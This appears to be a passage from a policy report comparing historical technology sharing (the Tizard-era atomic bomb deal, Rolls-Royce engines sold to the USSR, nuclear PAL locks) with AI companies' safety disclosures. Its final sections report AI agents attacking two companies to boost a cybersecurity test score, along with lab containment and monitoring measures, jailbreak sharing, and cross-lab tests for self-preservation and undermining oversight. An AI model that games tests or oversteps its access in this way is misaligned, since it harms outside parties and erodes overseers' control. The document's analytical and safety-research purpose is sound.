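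Other accounts stress more practical concerns. British officials doubted the Americans could keep the project secret, although a Soviet agent in Britain, John Cairncross, had already passed the MAUD report to Moscow. They also feared the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war, as it had after the First World War, and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

These fears were reasonable, but staying independent would have protected Britain only if it could build a bomb alone. The MAUD Committee had already concluded that full-scale production plants would have to be in the United States.

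### How Britain lost its bargaining position

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American programme received far more money. Its progress astonished British scientists who visited in 1942. On 30 July Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He wrote that Britain still had something to contribute to a merger with the American project but would soon have little or nothing.

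Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed a month earlier to share information without restrictions, but had not written it down. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that this let the Americans in charge of the project be unaware of the policy, or pretend to be.

By then, Bush and his colleague James Conant had decided they no longer needed British help. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and should share no more than it had to. Some American officials also suspected that Britain wanted their research to build a profitable atomic industry after the war. Their suspicion grew because the director of the British project came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a large company.

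In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only information that it could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project. The Americans stopped sharing information about bomb design, the properties of plutonium and several ways of making bomb materials. Britain retaliated by sending no more scientists, which slowed work in the United States. The Americans then ended the exchange altogether.

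British officials now had to consider what they could do alone, which in bargaining is called their outside option. They made the following estimates.

| What Britain would need | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| A plant producing 1 kilogram of bomb-grade uranium a day | Up to £3 million for research and £50 million for construction |
| A reactor in Canada producing 1 kilogram of plutonium a day | £5 million |
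| Plants to supply the reactor with heavy water | £5 million to £10 million |
| Production of uranium metal | £1.5 million |

The project would also need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and the reactor alone might take five years. Britain would have to disrupt other war production for a bomb that would probably arrive too late to affect the war in Europe. The officials unanimously recommended trying again to gain American cooperation.

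Britain still had expertise the Americans wanted. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had concluded that a few British scientists could help enough to justify showing them secrets of weapon design. They particularly wanted James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and wanted Peierls to discuss bomb design with Robert Oppenheimer. The American company building a uranium plant also asked for British comments on its plans. The Americans had been reading British reports for years, so they probably needed the tacit knowledge of the people who had done the work.

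### The Quebec Agreement

Churchill repeatedly pressed Roosevelt to restore the exchange. He and his advisers assured the Americans that Britain wanted the information for weapons after the war rather than for commercial gain. On 19 August 1943 the two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which combined their atomic projects on these terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
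- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to others without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what commercial or industrial benefits Britain could have from atomic energy after the war.

A committee of American, British and Canadian members would supervise the project. Its members and their close advisers could exchange information on everything, while researchers could exchange it fully only with people working on the same part of the project. The committee would make separate arrangements for the design and operation of large plants, allowing only exchanges that helped to finish the bomb quickly.

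Churchill considered this the best deal he could get and accepted the limits on industry in exchange for information that Britain could use to build its own bomb later. Stimson disliked the consent clause, and Congress would probably have rejected it, but Roosevelt did not tell Congress about the agreement.

Britain's right to refuse consent gave it little influence over the bombing of Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes only minor discussion in London about the proper form for giving consent. Churchill approved the bomb's use on 1 July 1945. By then the Americans had paid for the project and built the weapon, and a refusal could have badly damaged the alliance.

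The clauses on information also gave Britain less than it had hoped. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), used the clauses' vague wording to keep British scientists away from work he considered unnecessary for them. For example, a British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal received data from American research reactors but not from the large reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

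### Promises that did not survive the war

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They agreed in a short note, or aide-mémoire, to continue full collaboration on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, unless both governments agreed to end it. They also rejected the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's proposal to tell the world about the bomb, which he hoped would prevent an arms race.

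The note depended heavily on Roosevelt. Brown found that Roosevelt never showed it to anyone in his government. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill's reply appears in American diplomatic papers as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, signed another promise in November 1945, this time with the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister. It called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Arneson's memorandum for senior American diplomats, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, recounts the dispute that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to American help building its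 plants. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science.

Congress settled the matter in August 1946 by passing the McMahon Act, which made it a crime, punishable by death in some cases, to share restricted atomic information. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had allowed some international exchange, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was considering it and strengthened the supporters of secrecy.

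Part of Britain's difficulty was a commitment problem, since nothing made the United States keep its promises once it no longer needed British help. Secrecy made this worse, because Roosevelt could not easily bind later governments with promises he had hidden from them. Congress had not heard of the Quebec Agreement when it passed the McMahon Act, and its atomic energy committee received a summary only in May 1947.

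### Uranium for information

Britain's remaining leverage came from uranium ore. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to divide new supplies equally for the time being. Most of the ore came from the Belgian Congo. Britain had barely begun its programme, so it accumulated far more than it needed, while the growing American programme ran short. The United States also still needed British consent, at least formally, to use an atomic bomb.

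The Americans reopened negotiations in late 1947. In January 1948 the three governments reached an informal arrangement called the modus vivendi, Latin for a temporary way of getting along. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and so ended Britain's right to withhold consent. The United States gained a larger share of the uranium, and Britain gained access to information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. According to a briefing note in State Department files, an informal arrangement would not need the Senate's approval.

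Britain gave up more than it received. Arneson reports that the United States consistently got most of the available ore and that British stocks fell to what current operations needed. He acknowledges that the Americans shared less information than Britain wanted. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Britain asked for complete cooperation, but Brown observes that the Americans had already achieved their aims. Britain might have kept more leverage by releasing the ore in smaller amounts, each in exchange for specific information.

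The discovery of a spy then ended the remaining chance of a joint programme. Klaus Fuchs had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, as a member of the British team. After the war he led theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. In early 1950 he confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Sharing people as well as documents had allowed Fuchs to bring American experience back to Britain, but it had also allowed him to give it to the Soviets.

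### The return to full exchange in 1958

Attlee's government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Brown concludes that British leaders wanted the bomb because they feared the Soviet Union, distrusted the United States and wanted Britain to remain a great power. The McMahon Act therefore helped make Britain a nuclear state.

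Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but this did not restore full cooperation with the United States. A month later, the Americans tested a much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which again left Britain several years behind. Churchill's government decided in 1954 to develop its own.

The breakthrough came after the Sputnik launch in October 1957, which made American leaders fear they were falling behind in missiles. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to President Eisenhower that they pool their efforts, and later that month Eisenhower promised to encourage closer collaboration. In July 1958, after Congress had relaxed the McMahon Act, the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

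It is unclear how much Britain's own hydrogen bomb contributed. Brown emphasises Sputnik and Macmillan's diplomacy. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came in November 1957, after Eisenhower's promise, so the test cannot explain the promise. But American officials knew that the British programme was well advanced, and the test probably made it easier to justify such a broad agreement. Britain had shown that it could build the weapon even if the United States withheld information, and it now had useful results to offer.

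Britain was ahead in the theory of the bomb in 1941, but the United States had overtaken it by mid-1942. Britain's early sharing of its research probably brought the American bomb forward, because the MAUD report persuaded doubtful officials that the research was worth continuing. Without it, the United States might not have had a bomb ready by August 1945. But Britain could not have built one during the war even if it had kept its research to itself.

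By sharing, Britain therefore gave up a lead it could not have held for long. Its greater mistake was probably waiting until it had little left to offer. An agreement in 1941 would have given Britain better formal terms, but the factories would still have been American, and a later Congress could have ended that agreement too.

### The sale of jet engines to the Soviet Union

Britain also shared its jet research with the United States. Tizard told Bush in 1940 that Britain was working on jet engines but gave few details. By July 1941 Bush had realised that Whittle's engine was far ahead of American efforts, and General Electric went on to build an American version.

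The Rolls-Royce Nene, a later British jet engine, first ran in October 1944. Rolls-Royce designed it to produce 5,000 pounds of thrust, and it was the most powerful jet engine of its time, though British aircraft makers used it relatively little. In 1946 Attlee's government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell engines to the Soviet Union, and over the next year the company supplied a few dozen, including Nenes and smaller Derwents.

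The Soviet Union needed better engines. It had been making copies of two German designs, the Junkers 004 and the BMW 003, which were advanced but wore out quickly because Germany had lacked the rare metals for more durable ones.

Soviet engineers copied the British engines without a licence. They measured the Derwent's parts and analysed its materials fairly quickly, but they struggled to reproduce Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that keeps its shape under stress at high temperatures. Their first substitute withstood the heat but slowly deformed. They were testing the first copy by the end of 1947, and uneven burning soon cracked its combustion chambers. The Soviet Union still went on to produce about 859 of these engines.

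The Nene had a greater effect. Soviet engineers developed their copies into the VK-1, the first mass-produced Soviet jet engine. The Nene and its copies powered the MiG-15 fighter, which first flew in December 1947 and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories built more than 13,000 MiG-15s, and other countries built at least 4,000 under licence. During the Korean War, the MiG-15 outclassed the straight-winged jet fighters it met. The Grumman Panther, an American fighter used in the war, also had a version of the Nene.

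Before the sale, Britain was clearly ahead of the Soviet Union in jet engines. Within about three years, the Soviet Union had a first-rate fighter with an engine based on a British design. Its own factories could now make the engine, so it no longer needed to buy from Rolls-Royce and had a better outside option.

Without the sale of Rolls-Royce engines, the Soviet Union would probably still have built jet fighters, but with weaker or less reliable engines for some years. Its jet programme began before the Rolls-Royce engines arrived, and in 1945 the government had ordered a fighter with a German engine. The MiG-15's swept wings, which helped it fly close to the speed of sound, did not come from Rolls-Royce.

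Some historians consider Britain's 1946 decision to sell aircraft engines to the Soviet Union a serious blunder, since British and American forces soon fought aircraft with British-designed engines. Others stress that the Cold War had hardly begun, that Attlee wanted better relations with Moscow, and that Britain badly needed export earnings after the United States ended its wartime aid. Attlee's government may have made a reasonable guess about Soviet intentions that turned out to be wrong. But a finished engine is almost impossible to take back, so even a small chance of hostility should have counted heavily against the sale.

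After the Tizard Mission, the Americans used the magnetron against Britain's enemy and sent improved radar sets back. The Soviet Union paid for the British engines, but it had no reason to share its improvements, and Britain could not stop it from copying the engines.

### Weapons compared with safety methods

Sharing safety research is probably less risky than these cases suggest. The magnetron, the bomb and the Nene were valuable because they made armed forces more powerful, whereas much safety research would add little to a rival's power. A closer comparison is nuclear locks, which rivals considered sharing during the Cold War.

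Britain's wartime experience may make sharing AI research look safer than it is. Radar and atomic bombs required enormous factories, so a country that received the research needed years and a great deal of money to benefit from it. An AI developer that already has computers and skilled staff might adopt a shared training method within weeks.

The first two transfers were also between friendly countries, which became allies against Germany and Japan. Even so, the United States restricted atomic information as soon as it thought it could manage without Britain. Rivals have less reason to trust each other and no common enemy, although the danger of a serious AI accident might give them a common interest. The Soviet Union was closer to a rival, but in 1946 it was also a recent ally, and the British government hoped it would remain friendly.

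Three famous cases can't establish how often sharing weakens the giver. People remember the magnetron and the Nene partly because their effects were large, and historians are much less likely to write about a transfer that made little difference to either side.

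## When did nuclear rivals share safety devices, and when did they refuse?

The United States explained the basic idea of a coded lock for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. From 1994 it also shared much more complex safety devices with Russia. It did not share such devices with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan around 2000, although an unauthorised launch by either country could have started a nuclear war. The main study of these decisions attributes them to how complex the devices were and how much the two countries' engineers trusted each other, but politics and law also played a part.

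### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the late 1950s the United States kept many of its weapons at European allies' bases, and members of Congress worried that only a few American guards controlled them. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, showed Congress a prototype lock in 1961. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

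A nuclear weapon explodes when an electrical system fires detonators, which set off ordinary explosives that squeeze the nuclear material. A permissive action link (PAL) holds a switch in that system open, so the detonators can't fire until the crew enters a code from higher command.

The simplest PALs were mechanical combination locks. The first electromechanical version took a four-digit code, so it had only 10,000 possible combinations. A thief who tried one code every ten seconds would find the right one in less than 28 hours. A skilled thief might also have taken the weapon apart and bypassed the switch.

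Later PALs used longer codes and shut down after a few wrong attempts. Some accepted several codes, so commanders could unlock one group of weapons and keep the others locked. Engineers also built the lock deep into the weapon, so anyone trying to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon first.

Other devices protect against accidents. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes environmental sensors that prevent an explosion unless they detect the conditions of a real attack in the right order, such as free fall and certain changes in pressure, which a bomb in a burning lorry would not go through. A "strong link" blocks the current until it receives a particular signal. A "weak link" is a necessary part that fails early in a fire, so the weapon is disabled before the strong link can fail.

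Engineers could explain the early coded switch without describing the weapon behind it. But an acceleration sensor has to match the missile that carries it. If it is set to require too much acceleration, the weapon will fail in a real attack, and if it is set to require too little, it gives poor protection. Anyone helping a rival adjust such a sensor would need to know how the rival's missile flies, and would probably reveal something about their own.

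### Ding's four cases

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shared nuclear safety devices. He compared four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Possible recipient | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic PAL concepts | Very little | Yes |
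| China, 1990–99 | Complex devices | Visits, but no joint work on weapons | No |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Very little | No |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Extensive | Yes |

Ding argues that rivals can share simple ideas by describing them, even if their engineers have never met. Sharing complex devices also requires passing on tacit knowledge, so engineers have to spend time with their rivals and judge how much they can safely reveal, which they can do only if they already trust one another.

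The United States could help the Soviet Union develop locks for its nuclear weapons just by describing the American ones. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, talked about the new locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Soviet engineers could learn from such a description that a lock of this kind was practical and that the Americans thought it worth having, and could then design their own. Arrow explained that information is hard to sell because describing it to a buyer gives it away, but the Kennedy administration wasn't asking for payment.

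Russia received help with more complex technology. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials feared that Russia would lose control of its weapons and nuclear materials. Engineers at American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement on exchanging technical information about the safety and security of warheads.

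### Why China never received the devices

The fullest account of the Chinese case is Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), which describes the contacts he helped build as director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997.

China had asked for help with PALs before the events in Ding's case. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought back the request in 1982 after visiting China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. The US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

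By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a weapon's ordinary explosives go off at a single point. They also seemed to lack explosives that resist fire and impact.

When Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, his hosts said they were particularly interested in working on weapon safety and security. He recommended including that work in a joint programme, but the State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised it.

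American scientists hoped to start with easier subjects and build enough trust with their Chinese counterparts to discuss weapon safety later. The two sides held workshops from 1996 and spent a week in Beijing in June 1998 demonstrating how to guard and track nuclear materials, but they never got as far as discussing weapon safety.

In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. China's weapons laboratories then broke off direct contact with the American ones (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secret information, which had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It also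 advised the U.S. government to weigh the benefits of scientific contact, including for safety.

An attempt to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. A Chinese general wanted the US government to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree it had been legal, but because of the Cox Report, too many of them believed it could not have been beneficial.

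Hecker's account supports Ding's view that engineers need trust before they can share complex devices, since the Americans had planned the programme on that assumption. But it also suggests that the US government was more of an obstacle than the engineers, who wanted to go further but were held back. Political decisions were therefore partly responsible for the lack of trust between engineers. Hecker championed the programme, so he may underestimate the reasons for caution.

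### Other explanations for the pattern

Political hostility alone does not explain who received help. The United States shared the idea of the PAL with the Soviet Union in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises. It refused to give Pakistan complex devices even after 2001, when Pakistan was helping the American war effort in Afghanistan. But the risk of criticism in Congress helps to explain why American officials kept the Chinese programme so narrow. After China violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, anything that looked like help for its weapons programme was easy to attack.

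Concern about spreading nuclear weapons fits all four cases fairly well. The Soviet Union already had a large arsenal, and helping Russia made it less likely that Russian weapons and materials would reach other countries. Washington suspected China of links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and help with its warheads might have looked like a reward for doing so. This explanation is weaker for a simple lock, which does not help anyone build a bomb, than for a device that engineers must fit into a warhead, because they may have to discuss the warhead's design.

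The treaty was a poor reason to refuse China in 1982. It forbids nuclear states to help non-nuclear states acquire the bomb, but it counts China as a nuclear state because China tested a weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The treaty also bans handing over weapons or control of them, but supplying a lock under Chinese control would not do that. The legal barrier was much stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty doesn't recognise as a nuclear state. American secrecy laws also restricted sharing with both countries. Governments can sometimes get round such limits, as the United States did for Russia by signing a special agreement.

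The Cox Report cannot explain the decisions made between 1990 and 1998 because it came after them. Its main effect was to end a relationship that might eventually have led to cooperation on weapon safety.

The United States may also have had less to fear from sharing with an equal. Hecker notes that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out only about 45. The Americans worked with the Russians as peers, but China had more to learn. An engineer who explained how to protect a warhead might therefore have revealed little new to a Russian colleague but a great deal to a Chinese one. By this reasoning, a leader finds it easiest to share complex safety methods with a rival that has almost caught up.

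Four cases are not enough to separate these explanations. Russia had close contact between engineers, a friendlier government and a mature weapons programme at the same time. Ding's explanation is most convincing for the difference between the Soviet and Pakistani cases, because the Soviet Union, a bitter enemy, received a simple idea, while Pakistan, a partner, did not receive a complex device. A case in which engineers trusted each other but their governments were hostile would make the explanation stronger.

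### Could a safer arsenal be more dangerous?

Peter Feaver, another political scientist, raised an objection to helping states make their weapons safer. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), he described what he called the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their weapons to work always when they give the order and never otherwise, but measures that serve one aim often hurt the other. For example, a country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles is unlikely to launch one by mistake, but it may be unable to respond quickly to an attack.

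Permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, can lead to risk compensation, in which a safety measure encourages people to take more risk. A government that trusts its locks may put warheads on missiles, send them to more bases and keep them ready to fire. Each weapon is then harder to use without permission, but the country may be more likely to have an accident or to launch because of a false alarm.

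RAND reports that American policymakers had this fear about Pakistan and saw it as a reason to withhold PALs. The objection is strongest for a state that still stores its warheads separately, as Pakistan was thought to do. It is weaker for Russia, which already had many weapons ready to launch in 1994, so better safety devices were unlikely to change its practices much. A state without foreign help may also make its weapons readier to launch anyway, for fear of losing them in a surprise attack, and those weapons would then have worse locks.

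A PAL is built to stop a weapon from working, so recipients also worried that a rival could build in a way to disable their weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that Pakistanis feared a secret "kill switch" in American equipment. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government had debated sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided that the law did not permit it. Instead, it spent almost $100 million on other help with nuclear security, including night-vision equipment.

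Simple ideas are also easier to share when the recipient fears a backdoor. Soviet engineers who heard about the PAL could build one from their own parts, so they had no foreign device to check for one.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

A promise to share something later is much less convincing than a transfer that has already happened. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. He saw it as safer than relying on the threat of mutual destruction. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, feared that a missile shield would let the United States attack first, by stopping the few Soviet missiles that survived.

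According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) when he met Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible. They argued about SDI again at Reykjavik in October 1986, where Gorbachev said the United States would not even share its equipment for oil wells or dairies.

Gorbachev had good reason to doubt Reagan's promise to share missile defenses. Reagan may well have been sincere, but the system did not exist yet, so a later president and Congress would have to keep the promise, and he could not bind them. By then the United States might have a working shield, and the Soviet Union would have had no way to enforce the promise. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described.

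The final American proposal at Reykjavik did not remove this difficulty. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) shows Reagan offering a pledge that, for ten years, neither country would leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and both could continue the research, development and testing it allowed. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep SDI research in the laboratory for at least ten years. According to the history centre RRCHNM, the Soviets worried that tests in space could lead to weapons that attack from space. For Gorbachev, a limit on testing would protect the Soviet Union immediately, while the promise to share depended on American goodwill in the distant future.

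The Americans described the PAL at once, so the Soviet Union did not have to rely on a promise. The PAL also gave neither side a better chance of winning a war, whereas a working missile shield might have.

### Did the recipients use what they learned?

The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to at least some of its weapons. The public record does not show how much the American disclosure contributed to this. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons under strict central control, and their engineers could have thought of a coded lock without help. The disclosure may have saved them some time or persuaded doubtful officials that locks were worth having.

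Pakistani officials have said their country developed its own system of codes. If so, refusing to share PALs did not keep Pakistan from having them, though outsiders cannot check whether its locks work as well as American ones would have.

China's position is even less clear. Hecker and his colleagues thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Russian sources show that Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had worked together since 1992, but contain little about safety or security. China improved other safety features without American help. In July 1996 it tested a nuclear device with explosives that are hard to set off by accident, according to a history of Chinese nuclear testing that Hecker cites.

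The best evidence that sharing worked comes from the protection of nuclear materials. Chinese scientists who trained at American laboratories from 1984 went on to build China's system for tracking these materials. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive materials. Hecker believes these methods also reached China's weapons sites through its civilian institutes, but he cannot be sure how widely they spread because the Americans had lost direct contact with those sites.

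### Did the United States lose bargaining power?

There is no sign that the United States lost bargaining power by telling the Soviet Union about PALs. The locks did not make Soviet weapons more destructive or help them reach their targets, and the Americans had not been withholding the idea to trade it for something. In the Nash model, sharing it probably did little to improve what the Soviet Union could get without a deal, and it reduced a danger both countries faced.

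Sharing complex devices requires contact between engineers, which can put the giver at a greater disadvantage. Hecker believes that Chinese scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and did research. China later rebuilt its main weapons laboratory along similar lines. If he is right, China also learned how to run a better weapons programme from visits intended to build trust. He stresses that China's own efforts and its students' years at foreign universities mattered a great deal, so the laboratory visits probably explain only part of its progress.

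The Americans also learned from these visits. In 1990 Chinese hosts gave five American visitors extraordinary access to their test site and laboratories, though they knew three of the five worked on foreign intelligence. When contact ended, the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme. China's laboratories were still working with Russia's in 2020.

Refusing to share therefore left American officials knowing less about China's weapons, and it did not stop China from improving them. After 2014 some experts from the two countries continued to meet through Stanford University. Brandt and Hecker explain that the meetings largely avoided the danger of giving away technology by focusing on which threats to prepare for and what a security system should achieve, so each country could build its own equipment. But official cooperation on nuclear security has since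 broken down, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that still brings together experts from both countries.

### An AI equivalent of the PAL

Several people in AI policy have used the PAL as a precedent. Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, has called for an AI equivalent, a safety technology that the United States could share even with its rivals. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and on which Matheny served, also drew on the precedent. RAND concludes from it that experts need to meet well before their governments want them to share anything important.

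The comparison is most useful for methods that let people keep control of an AI system. Governments want their weapons to obey them, and they probably want the same of their AI. A rival would therefore have its own reasons to adopt a good method, as the Soviet Union did with locks on nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear safety devices is weaker for methods that change the AI system itself. A permissive action link (PAL), which locks a nuclear weapon against unauthorized use, does not make the bomb more powerful, but training on human feedback can make a model much more useful. RAND adds that a government could use the same training to make a model follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. It also notes that interpretability discoveries have, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs for AI systems. Such designs would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, who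 have trouble buying advanced chips.

Feaver's objection also applies to AI. RAND compares sharing safety technology to giving a rival seatbelts and brakes, which might encourage it to drive faster. An army that trusts its AI more may give it more dangerous work. This could be a serious problem if the shared method makes the AI more reliable but not reliable enough for war.

The United States also had a finished device to share in 1962, a coded lock for nuclear bombs. Engineers could test whether the lock opened without its code, and the bomb it secured did not change from month to month. Nobody has an equally reliable way to control the most advanced AI systems, and a method that works on one model may fail on the next. The closest equivalents today are probably narrow tools, such as a check that stops an AI agent from deleting files without permission.

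Sharing may be easier in AI because many American and Chinese researchers already work together, which may have given them some of the trust and common experience that nuclear weapons engineers lacked.

If the two countries keep to non-technical subjects, as RAND prefers, the United States might still learn something, since all three Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined require some form of incident reporting. But if Ding is right, officials who agree on a reporting form do not learn which foreign engineers they can trust with a complex safety method. Joint technical work on a harmless problem, like the 1998 demonstration in Beijing, would probably prepare them better.

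## What do competing AI companies share about safety, and what do they withhold?

Competing AI companies disclose much more about how their models fail than about how they train them to behave well. They publish test results, privately warn one another about attacks, and in one case have tested each other's models. Economists have found a roughly similar pattern in other industries, where rivals trade know-how when keeping it secret would earn them little.

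### What companies publish

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, the developer's safety tests and the risks they revealed. Competitors can read it. For example, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole cited Anthropic's system card when he told Congress that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking ability. A rival could learn from this result how good Mythos was at hacking, but not how to train a similar model.

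Companies also publish safety research and accounts of their precautions, sometimes with parts removed. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, links to Anthropic's studies of AI risks and to a redacted version of its August risk report.

An accident can lead a company to disclose more. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described what the company had changed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It runs them inside several layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of that isolation. It also monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools.

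If Birch were a competitor of OpenAI, it could copy this general plan, but it would still have to build the barriers for its own computers and find its own mistakes. The most useful lesson may be that OpenAI no longer trusts isolation alone to contain a highly capable model. Birch could act on that without learning anything about how OpenAI makes its models capable.

### The Frontier Model Forum

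The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which the industry set up in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

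| What members may share | Examples | What a recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Check whether the same attack works on its own model |
| Threats | Likely attackers and their methods | Watch for the same attacker |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own | Test its next model for the same ability before release |

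The agreement also restricts what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For instance, a company may use a rival's warning to improve its safeguards or to create training examples that fix a known safety gap.

These limits try to control capability externalities through contracts. They are probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns why a competitor's model failed cannot forget it when designing a new product. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion site, notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

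Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used their information-sharing agreement to exchange information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

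In May the Frontier Model Forum said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures and named no model that had become safer. The Forum was also judging its own programme, so its statement is weak evidence of how much the agreement has achieved.

Alder's method for training honest models would not fit easily into any of the three categories. Alder could tell the other members that a common training practice produces misleading answers, since that is a flaw in how a model works. It would not have to share the fix, and because the agreement is voluntary, it would not have to share the warning either.

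Companies outside the Forum receive nothing through this agreement. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Pooling information about distillation

Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to work together against distillation, which copies their models' abilities. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post that relays a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation, mainly because they suspected Chinese developers of copying their models.

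Each company sees only its own customers' traffic, so pooling information about it helps them detect attempts to copy their models. Suppose someone trying to copy the models sends 300,000 similar questions to each of three companies in the same week, from accounts that look unrelated. Each company might dismiss the traffic as ordinary heavy use, but together they would see 900,000 similar questions.

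Acting on the discovery is legally riskier. If three competitors agree to cut off the same customer, a court may treat that as a group boycott, meaning a joint refusal to deal. Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### The 2025 exercise in testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further than exchanging warnings in early summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's researchers, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked for five kinds of behaviour:

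- flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes
- reporting wrongdoing to outsiders
- trying to preserve itself
- helping people do harm
- undermining safety tests and human oversight

The tests used simulated situations, with some safeguards outside the model switched off. A company may, for example, put a filter between its model and the customer to block dangerous answers. Switching off the filter shows how the model itself behaves, but customers would probably have seen fewer bad answers than the testers did.

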